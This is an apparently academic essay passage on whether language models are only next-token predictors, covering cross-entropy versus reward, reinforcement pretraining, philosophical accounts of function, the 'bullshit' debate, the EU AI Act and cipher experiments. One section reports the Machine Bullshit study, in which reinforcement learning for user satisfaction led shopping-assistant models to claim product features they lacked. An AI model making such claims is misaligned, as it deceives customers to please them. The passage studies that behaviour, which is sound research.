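| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.004 |

Cross-entropy brings an overconfident model's probability back down to 0.7. A plain reward keeps pushing the probability up, in smaller and smaller steps, until the model never outputs "Tuesday". The usual description of pretraining, taken literally, describes a different procedure from the real one, and that procedure would produce a much worse model of how people write.

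A plain reward also pushes unlikely correct tokens much less than cross-entropy does. Under a plain reward, the average push on a correct token with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, an expression that also appears in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). When $p$ is 0.001, this push is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under cross-entropy.

If there is only one right answer, both schemes favour giving it a probability of 1, and they differ in how they divide their effort. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies problems of this kind, such as mathematics questions where a program can check the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the probability $p$ that the model succeeds, while the counterpart of cross-entropy raises $\log p$. The logarithm can be written as a series:

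$$\log p=-(1-p)-\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}-\dots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to keeping only the first term. The remaining terms hardly matter when a model nearly always succeeds, but they matter a lot for hard problems, because the logarithm multiplies each problem's gradient by $1/p$. This factor is 100 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 2 for one it solves half the time.

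Wu, Zhou and colleagues removed the $1/p$ factor from fine-tuning on example responses by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. This gives every token of the example a reward of 1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with the usual loss, and to 31.6% with the modified one.

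Wu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the very large gradients that the usual loss produces when an example contains an improbable token. Part of the gain may also come from the tests, which score a single final answer. The model generated its responses at temperature 1, and at that setting a model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer stray choices. If so, the modified loss does well partly because mathematics tests favour that concentration, and we shouldn't expect the same benefit where the aim is to reproduce the variety in human writing.

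McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, imagines two chess systems. One is trained on a large database of grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and chooses the move with the highest chance of winning. Suppose that in some position 70% of grandmasters would fall for a natural-looking move that loses, and 30% would find the winning one. A good predictor gives the losing move a probability of 0.7, while the engine always plays the winning move.

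McGoldrick says it would be strange to call the engine a "next-move predictor", and makes the same point about language models after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, since that training makes tokens more likely because they led to a right answer.

The comparison mixes two differences, whether a system maximises reward and what its moves are judged against. A predictor that gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess will learn to always name the grandmasters' most common move. It is then a maximiser too, but it still loses the game because its guesses are judged against a record of what people played. The engine wins because its moves are judged by the outcome of the game.

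McGoldrick also writes that the engine "is trying to choose a move that wins". This is fair because McGoldrick has stipulated that the engine compares moves by their chance of winning. But a language model trained on outcomes might have picked up habits that usually led to reward, without comparing any outcomes. The analogy is therefore more convincing about what reinforcement learning favours than about how the resulting model works.

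### Samples, targets and consequences

Writing cross-entropy as a policy gradient also hides several practical differences between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the text supplies the right token, so the program can push that token's logit up by 0.999 even if the model gave it a probability of only 0.001. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model has produced. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem and the program samples eight responses, the chance that at least one is right is about 0.8%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that when all of them fail, standard practice is to compute no gradient for that problem. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained model, which already succeeds often enough for some of the samples to be right.

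The targets in pretraining are also fixed, because the text exists before training starts and stays the same as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the program scores responses that the model itself writes, so the responses change as the model does. Two quite different proofs of a theorem may both get a reward of 1.

Finally, the model's tokens have consequences in reinforcement learning but not in pretraining, where teacher forcing rules them out. For example, an agent's tokens can run a program whose output becomes part of its input. Reinforcement learning also often gives one reward to a long series of tokens instead of scoring each one. McGoldrick's sketch of the training loop applies the reward for a whole response to every token in it. If a response of 2,000 tokens reaches the right answer, all 2,000 become more likely, including those in a false step that the model later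 corrected.

The loss alone is not a reliable way to recognise prediction training. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a method called rejection sampling. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the best ones, and developers fine-tune the model on those with the ordinary next-token loss. Each gradient step works exactly as in pretraining, but the model wrote the training text itself, and the text was included because it was judged good.

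*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the program keeps all the successful responses and discards the rest, the average gradient of this loss is the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success. So a model trained only on next-token prediction could still be optimised for success at a task. To tell what a model was optimised for, one has to know how its training text was chosen as well as the loss.

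### Reinforcement learning on pretraining text

Some researchers have applied reinforcement learning to the prediction of ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in writing before guessing each next token. Given "Electric force grows with charge", for instance, the model writes out its reasoning about what might follow and then makes a final guess. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text, where the next word is "size", and 0 if it doesn't. The program samples eight attempts at each position and makes the successful ones, including their reasoning, more likely.

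Despite the method's name, they didn't pretrain a model from scratch. They started with a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason step by step, and used text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A smaller model filtered out the tokens that were too easy to be worth reasoning about. They then measured how often the guess was right on text they had kept out of training:

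| Model | Easier tokens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, naming its most likely token | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The original model predicted very poorly when it reasoned first, so most of the training's effect was to make the reasoning usable. After training, reasoning first scored three to four points higher than simply naming the most likely token, but it required generating a whole chain of thought for each guess.

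In this experiment, training actually rewarded the model for predicting the next token correctly. Each correct guess earns the same reward of 1, which favours always guessing the most likely token. If 70% of writers would continue with "Monday", the best policy is to guess "Monday" every time. Dong and colleagues report accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model's final guesses still reflect how often people write each continuation.

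They also continued training the original model on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss. Its score on a separate set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, whereas the reinforced model scored 56.3%. The ordinary loss probably taught the model to write like the published solutions, without the long reasoning it had relied on. Both procedures fit the words "training it to predict the next token", but they had opposite effects on the same model when applied to the same text.

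*Reinforcement Pre-Training* soon had successors. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a text instead of the next token. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) criticise *Reinforcement Pre-Training* for its all-or-nothing reward and its reliance on a model that could already reason. In their method, a base model writes a short thought, and the reward is how much the thought increases the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. If the thought raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69.

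*RLP* proves that the average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so it is highest when the model's probabilities after the thought match the frequencies. The method thus uses full reinforcement learning, with sampling and rewards, to match those frequencies. It raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the *RLP* model scored 42.5% and the conventionally trained model 39.9%, so about half of the advantage remained.

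The zero point of the reward is arbitrary in *RLP* too. A thought gets a negative reward when the next token would have been more probable without it. The program then compares each thought's reward with the average reward of the other thoughts it sampled at the same position. The probability without any thought is the same for all of them, so it cancels. If one thought lowers the next token's probability from 0.2 to 0.15 and the others lower it to 0.1, the step makes the first thought more likely, despite its negative reward.

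### Reward as an update

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), Ringer argues that a model in ordinary reinforcement learning does not receive rewards, unlike a dog that learns to sit because it likes the biscuits it gets. The model first produces a batch of outputs. Separate code then computes a reward for each one, and the training program uses these numbers to decide how to change the weights. The reward never enters the model's input. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, even though none of the dogs was ever given a biscuit.

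The comparison with breeding is right about where the reward acts but not about how a gradient step works. A breeder chooses among finished animals, while a gradient step changes all the weights of a single model in a direction the program has calculated. "Selection" is therefore also a metaphor, though a less misleading one than the biscuit.

The loss in pretraining is likewise used only to compute the update. The model does receive the correct token, because teacher forcing makes it part of the input at the next position. A network could in principle use that token to work out how improbable it had seemed one position earlier. Similarly, a coding agent may read that its tests have failed before it finishes a response. Models can thus have evidence about how well they are doing, but neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning needs them to have it in order to change their weights.

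A developer could put the reward in the model's input, as a reader of Ringer's post pointed out, but common methods don't. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models learn the goal of getting more reward. Ringer thought it obvious that they wouldn't, because a model never sees any reward, but this is too strong, since a model can read about rewards and about its own training without receiving any reward.

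Ringer recommends taking any argument about AI that uses the word "reward" and rewriting it without that word, to see whether it still convinces. Turner suggests "cognition-updater" as a substitute in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which Ringer's post draws on. The term is ugly, but it doesn't suggest that a model wants the thing it names. Some researchers have recently taken a similar view. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research asks which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait of a model more or less common.

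If reward is a multiplier in an update, the mathematics gives no reason to think of it as pleasure, or of a penalty as pain. Depending on the choice of baseline, someone could describe the same pretraining run as giving every wrong token a reward of −1 or a reward of +1, and the network would perform the same computations and end with the same weights. If a negative reward were enough for suffering, whether the network suffered would depend on which description a person preferred. The signs of the rewards are therefore no evidence that language models have experiences, though this doesn't prove that they have none.

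## Whether a training objective gives a model its function

We can describe a gradient step exactly without deciding what the finished model is for. Grzankowski and colleagues take the network's function to be predicting the next token, because developers optimised it to do that, much as a corkscrew's function is opening bottles. This inference depends on what gives a thing its function, and the three main philosophical accounts of that lead to different conclusions about language models.

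### Three accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by defining a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing is there. *The Strangeness of Functions* suggests that selection makes this kind of explanation possible, even though a heart must exist before it can pump. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, so hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. The noise played no part in that. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into what philosophers call the selected-effect account.

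A base model's weights have their current values because those values give high probability to the tokens that come next in human writing. On the selected-effect account, predicting text is therefore a good candidate for the model's function. However, gradient descent may not count as selection, since it adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many, and Millikan's version of the account requires a lineage of copies. Wright's definition is looser and seems to fit. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is close enough to evolution to satisfy theories of representation that require a history of selection.

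After pretraining, an assistant goes through post-training, which changes its weights because some responses pleased raters or passed tests. Developers also compare finished versions and release the ones that do best, which is selection in the ordinary sense. An assistant's selected effects therefore include producing good responses as well as predicting text.

On the designer's-intention account, an artefact's function is whatever its makers meant it to do. Suppose one company trains a network on next-token prediction to suggest words on a phone keyboard, and another trains an identical network as the starting point for a chatbot. The first network's function is to predict words, while the second's is to be developed into something else. Both companies used the same objective, so on this account the objective can't determine the function. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) moves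 even further from training, characterising artefacts by the plans people have for using them. The plan for an assistant is that someone types a request and reads the reply.

Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. On this causal-role account, the part's history doesn't matter. In a chat program, the network's function is to supply next-token probabilities to the procedure that picks the tokens. That seems to support the label "next-token predictor", but the support doesn't come from training, because a network that had the same weights by luck would have the same function.

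| Account | Function of a base model | Function of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effect | Predicting text | Predicting text, and producing responses that raters or tests favour |
| Designer's intention | Usually, serving as the starting point for other models | Answering questions and carrying out tasks |
| Causal role | Supplying next-token probabilities to the program around it | The same |

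The choice matters because a function sets a standard for failure. GPT-2 continued Kelsey Piper's question about the president in 1880 with an invented resignation. It may have been a poor predictor, but a good predictor could also continue those words with fiction. An assistant that gave such a reply would be failing at what its developers built it to do. Critics of the causal-role account often point out that it has trouble with failure. A stopped heart contributes nothing to circulation, yet we still want to say that it is for pumping.

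### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues start from the idea that a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do. Their argument that assistants are more than predictors then has five steps:

1. What a thing is for depends on what its makers designed and optimised it to do.
2. Its function can change if the makers rework it for a new use, but a new use alone isn't enough.
3. Pretraining optimises a network to predict the next token, which makes it a next-token predictor.
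4. Post-training reworks the same network to answer questions, give advice, make jokes and so on.
5. A post-trained model is therefore more than a next-token predictor.

Two household products support the second step. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and added colours and moulds to make it a better one. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is now a toy and no longer a wallpaper cleaner. WD-40 is named after water displacement and its fortieth formula. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better, so they call it "just a water displacer".

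By this test, a base model remains just a predictor however people use it. Prompting it well to get answers is like spraying WD-40 on a hinge, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The paper's title denies that LLMs in general are just next-token predictors, but the Play-Doh argument establishes this only for post-trained models.

Even that boundary is not entirely sharp. A developer could spend months improving the hidden script in a chatbot like the one Shanahan describes. This would optimise the chatbot for answering questions without changing the model inside it. Developers also choose the pretraining text, often by training small models on different mixtures and comparing how well those models answer test questions. This partly optimises the base model for a use other than prediction before post-training starts.

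They conclude that an assistant is a next-token predictor and something more, but the comparison with Play-Doh also supports a stronger conclusion. If post-training changes a model as the manufacturer changed Play-Doh, an assistant should no longer be a next-token predictor. Which conclusion is right probably depends on the training, since instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss and heavy reinforcement learning replaces it.

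WD-40 is a harder case than they allow, since its maker advertises it as a lubricant. That would probably make it a lubricant on the designer's-intention account, whether or not the formula has changed. Their verdict depends on giving the history of improvements more weight than the makers' stated purpose. For assistants, the history and the stated purpose agree, so the argument works on either account.

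### The gene's-eye view

The other argument in the paper is about explanation. It compares people who say "just next-token prediction" with biologists who took the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams put forward in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made famous. On that view, natural selection acts on genes and only on genes. The argument runs:

1. The gene's-eye view leaves out things that biologists need in order to explain evolution and development.
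2. It does so because it concentrates on how genes build organisms and neglects the organisation of what they build.
3. "Just next-token prediction" likewise covers how a model assembles text and neglects the organisation of the text, which the model has learned.
4. It therefore loses explanations too, and we need a richer description of the model.

To support the first premise, Grzankowski and colleagues cite selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the genome. They argue that to understand these elements, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the element. They also borrow the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, the units that evolution copies, such as genes, and interactors, the units that succeed or fail in the world, such as organisms. Tokens correspond roughly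 to replicators, while sentences and paragraphs correspond roughly to interactors.

Selfish genetic elements are an awkward example, because defenders of the gene's-eye view regard them as some of their best evidence. The example also depends on selection at one level working against selection at another, and pretraining has no such conflict. By the chain rule of probability, the losses on individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole text, so a model can't do better on whole texts by doing worse on tokens overall. Post-training can create a conflict, for instance when developers reward responses that please raters but penalize the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The biological comparison therefore fits assistants better than base models, as the Play-Doh comparison did.

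The paper also describes a formal link between reinforcement learning and evolution. Picture the model's possible responses as types of individual in a population, with each type's probability as its share. The reward for a response then acts as fitness, and successful types spread until nearly everyone gives one of the best responses. That is a fair picture of training with a plain reward, but pretraining behaves differently. As the policy-gradient form of cross-entropy showed, the correct token earns a reward of $1/p$, so a type becomes fitter as it becomes rarer. If $f$ is how often writers choose a token, its average reward is $f/p$, the average over the whole population is 1, and the standard equation for such populations gives

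$$\text{change in share}=p\left(\frac{f}{p}-1\right)=f-p$$

Suppose 70% of writers continue with "Monday" and 30% with "Tuesday", but "Monday" makes up 90% of the population. "Monday" then averages a reward of 0.78 and "Tuesday" averages 3, so "Tuesday" spreads until it makes up 30% of the population. Biologists use the same kind of reasoning to explain why most species have about as many males as females. The link with evolution is therefore real, but it doesn't imply that one best response takes over.

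The paper also gives a simpler example of two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Next-token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model correctly names pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. A defender of "just next-token prediction" can still answer that the two models learned to predict different text, so the example shows that the objective explains little without the data.

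Grzankowski and colleagues also suggest that a system that looked only at the previous token might be a mere next-token predictor, whereas attention lets a model use the structure of whole passages. But next-token prediction means predicting from all the text so far, so a model that uses grammar and the plan of a paragraph to do this is doing the same task better than a system that sees only one token.

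The gene's-eye argument refutes the claim that "it predicts the next token" explains everything a model does. It shows that we need several levels of description, but it doesn't establish a function. In their own example, we have to mention lubrication to explain why a hinge stops squeaking after someone sprays it with WD-40, yet they deny that WD-40 is a lubricant. Similarly, we may have to mention question-answering to explain what a base model does, but that doesn't mean the model is for answering questions.

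### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Other philosophers have used the training task to reach a much harsher conclusion. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that the way developers designed ChatGPT makes everything it writes bullshit. Wyatt, in *Output first*, credits the article with setting off the recent debate. They use the word in a sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The argument goes roughly as follows:

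1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers designed ChatGPT to produce text that resembles human writing, by estimating likely next words, and did not design it to represent the world.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that they are to be convincing.
4. Either way it is indifferent to truth, so its outputs are bullshit, including the true ones.

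They call this "soft" bullshit, meaning that it involves no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing.

A rock has no intentions either, and we don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubts that looking like assertion is enough, since wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If a model has no intentions, it may not be saying anything, and then it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

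Fisher therefore offers a definition that doesn't mention mental states. "Mindless bullshitting" is answering a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the answer is true. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in 1992, although Fisher knew of no such incident. A month later it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of one. Fisher adds that other users could still get false stories, so the second reply isn't evidence of a lasting change, but it illustrates how a model might stop bullshitting. A program could check the text against outside sources before showing it, or retrieve the answer from those sources. The sources need not be reliable, because the definition requires only some attempt at checking.

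Fisher assumes that a model left to generate text freely does not assess truth. This is a claim about what the network computes, and the form of its output isn't enough to settle it. The argument by Hicks and colleagues has the same gap, because premise 2 is about the model's design while the conclusion is that the model is indifferent to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) supplies the missing step without argument, by asserting that a system is already bullshitting if its reward function is indifferent to truth.

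Training can favour models that keep track of facts, even though the pretraining loss doesn't measure truth, because these models predict encyclopaedias better than models that don't. Similarly, natural selection favours hawks that leave more offspring, and hawks have excellent eyesight because those that see well catch more food.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) makes a similar point with a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. A reader objected under the column that a compass becomes unreliable near the geographic pole. This objection improves the comparison, because a base model is also least reliable where what people usually write differs from what is true. Routledge also objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter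 has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. This matters less here, because Hicks and colleagues define soft bullshit as requiring no such motive.

Post-training for accuracy is evidence against premise 2. Wyatt reports an objection by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. If designing a model to produce human-like text is a reason to call it indifferent, then designing it to give correct answers should be a reason not to. But developers can reward correctness only where it can be checked, so a model might track truth in arithmetic and still be indifferent to it when describing wine.

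Training can also make matters worse. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied small Llama models that acted as shopping assistants. Each scenario gave the assistant information about a product, including whether it had a feature the customer wanted, or left that feature unspecified. The researchers then compared the models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, they counted how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

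| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's claims. An index near 1 means that the claims barely correlate with the beliefs. An honest model and a consistent liar would both have an index near 0, since each one's claims depend on what it believes. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

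These were small models, and a multiple-choice probability is a rough measure of belief. Still, the figures from before the training are some evidence against Hicks and colleagues' view. The assistant's claims already followed its information fairly well, although it too produced text by assigning probabilities to next tokens. If producing text that way were enough to make a model indifferent to truth, the later training would have had little truthfulness to damage. Both this result and the effect of accuracy training suggest that indifference to truth depends on what developers reward and isn't a property of language models as such.

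Wyatt would avoid the question of indifference and judge each output by whether it helps with the inquiry. On this view, a list of five invented journal articles is bullshit because it doesn't help someone find articles, but a referee's report that finds real flaws in a paper isn't. This fits ordinary usage better than calling every output bullshit. However, it gives up the inference from design, because nobody needs to know how developers trained the model in order to judge its output.

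### Objectives and purposes in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a system's objectives, outputs and intended purpose, which people conflate when they call a model a next-token predictor. It defines an AI system partly as one that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A recital adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

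The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 define explicit objectives as goals that developers encode directly, for instance as a cost function to optimise. Implicit objectives are goals that people can infer from a system's behaviour, and they may come from its training data. The guidelines treat both as internal to the system, while the intended purpose concerns its use in a particular context. A bank's chatbot could therefore be trained to minimise cross-entropy loss while its intended purpose is to help customers with their accounts.

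"Intended purpose" is close to the designer's-intention account, except that the intention is legally determined by what the provider has written. WD-40 would be a lubricant by that standard, because the maker's advertising counts. "Objectives" is a looser term. A cost function operates during training but not when the finished chatbot answers a customer, and the guidelines don't clearly distinguish it from a goal the system might pursue in use. The word covers so much software that its presence in the definition is no evidence that language models have aims.

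The Act's definition of general-purpose AI models also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that the right answers come from the data itself, as they do in next-token prediction. The words "including where" precede this description, so such training is typical but not required. The definition does require "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a model probably qualifies if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training used more than that. The law thus classifies general-purpose models by what they can do, and uses the amount of training mainly as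 a sign of those abilities.

### Function and aim

Hicks and colleagues also suggest, more cautiously, that ChatGPT may produce "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They argue that its developers refined it by a process much like artificial selection, and that selection gives a thing the same sort of directedness as human intentions. On this reasoning, ChatGPT intends to pass as an ordinary conversation partner. They acknowledge that the argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

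If selection implied intention, hearts would have intentions too. Natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood, but a heart isn't trying to do anything. A frog's heart can keep beating for some time after it is removed from the frog, with no blood to move. People can also have aims that correspond to no function. Someone may be trying to visit every railway station in Belgium, although nobody designed or selected them for it.

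Predicting the next token could therefore be a model's function on the selected-effect account even if the model does not try to do it. Goldstein and Levinstein treat a history of selection as only one of five conditions on representation. They ask separately whether a model's behaviour is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it, and find the evidence inconclusive.

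## What the objective predicts about a model's behaviour

People who disagree about what a language model is for can still use its training objective to predict what it will do. If knowing the objective helps researchers find failures they wouldn't otherwise have looked for, that is a good reason to describe models by their objective, whatever it implies about function or aims.

### The teleological approach

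In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that developers trained a model to solve, and ask which tasks should be hard for a model trained that way. Autoregression means predicting each token from those before it. They call their approach teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning a goal or end.

The idea comes from cognitive science. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished several levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. The computational level covers which problem the system solves and why, while lower levels cover the steps it takes and the hardware that carries them out. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices, regardless of how it carries digits. The psychologist John Anderson divided such a problem into the system's goal, its environment and the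 limits on its computing power. For a language model, McCoy and colleagues take these to be next-token prediction, internet text and the neural network, respectively. They leave post-training aside because pretraining is much longer.

They compare the failures they expect to human back pain. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why holding the spine upright strains it. A model trained to predict internet text might likewise have weaknesses that show when people use it for something else.

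To work out what these would be, they apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The shift cipher rot-13, for example, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so the first factor on the right is zero for every other sentence. The second factor, which is how common the correct sentence is in ordinary writing, shouldn't matter. But a trained model's estimates are imprecise. Suppose the correct decoding is that some names "were chanted". The model might rate "chanted" as ten times as good a fit to the code as "changed", while "changed" is fifty times as common in such a sentence. The model would then favour the wrong word by five to one. GPT-4 made exactly this substitution in one of their tests.

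McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They also predicted better results on tasks that are common in the training text, because the model has trained on more examples of them. Likely inputs should help too, but less often, since a model can usually handle an input it has never seen.

If a text gives a coded message and then its decoding, a perfect next-token predictor would decode the message without error, because no other continuation is correct. A model that fails here is predicting badly, so it isn't quite right to describe the failure as a conflict between next-word prediction and the task. The prediction about the model's behaviour therefore depends on both the objective and the fact that learning is imperfect.

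### Ciphers, lists and Pig Latin

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, most of which a short program could do perfectly. For the tasks that used sentences, they took likely ones from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to get grammatical but unlikely sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and shuffled those to get very unlikely ones. Most conditions had 100 examples. GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows:

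| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its versions differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, but language models still tended to be more accurate on the versions that appear more often in collections of internet text.

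The starkest result came from testing all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. The same method decodes them all, but a shift of 13, known as rot-13, is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12 because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common, and fewer than 3% at any other shift. When models failed, they often produced a famous quotation. For example, one message about a doctor of humanities was decoded as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian account, because a model that can't decode a message can rely only on how likely sentences are in general. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts, so its method was probably more general, but its accuracy still jumped at 13.

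Input likelihood had little effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can do only if the person's name appeared in its training data.

Researchers usually test language models for abilities that people want them to have. Someone testing whether a model could decode rot-13 would have no reason to vary how likely the decoded sentences were. McCoy and colleagues varied it because they were reasoning from the training objective, and their predictions held when they could easily have failed. Their result is the strongest argument for describing a model by what its developers trained it to do.

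### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

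In o1, the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. Making an acronym from the second letters of a list of words is rare, and earlier models were bad at it, but o1 scored 99.9%, against 100% for first letters. Because such high scores could hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. A shift of 12 also became harder to decode than a shift of 13 when the hidden sentences were less likely.

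OpenAI doesn't show users o1's reasoning, but it reports how many tokens the reasoning took. In all four tasks where the answer's probability varied, o1 used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for the rare task of forming acronyms from words' second letters than for the common one of using first letters, although it got nearly all of both right.

McCoy and colleagues think these results support their approach, since o1 was probably trained on next-token prediction as well as reasoning and shows signs of both. That is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to test. If any improvement counts as an effect of reinforcement and any remaining weakness as an effect of pretraining, almost every result will fit. The original predictions were better evidence because some results would have contradicted them.

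These accuracy figures also come from old models. A present-day agent can write and run code to decode any shift cipher, and McCoy and colleagues had already noticed that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better. They claimed only that some tasks would be harder than others for language models, not that the tasks were impossible.

### Why models invent facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model should be expected to hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors.

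Their proof compares generating statements with the apparently easier task of classifying them as valid or not. Suppose a model has to state a certain person's birthday. There are 365 possible statements, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Now set a test in which half the items are the valid statement and half are errors chosen at random. We can use the model to take this test by counting a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/364. In general, if there are $|V|$ valid statements and $|E|$ errors, the threshold is $1/|E|$, and the theorem is

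$$\text{error rate in generating}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate in classifying}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. Each error above the threshold makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their frequency in real text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the model gave such statements too much probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down slightly would lower the cross-entropy loss.

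If the model has never seen this person's birthday, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. No date passes the threshold, so the model classifies every statement as an error and gets half the test wrong. If $\delta$ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

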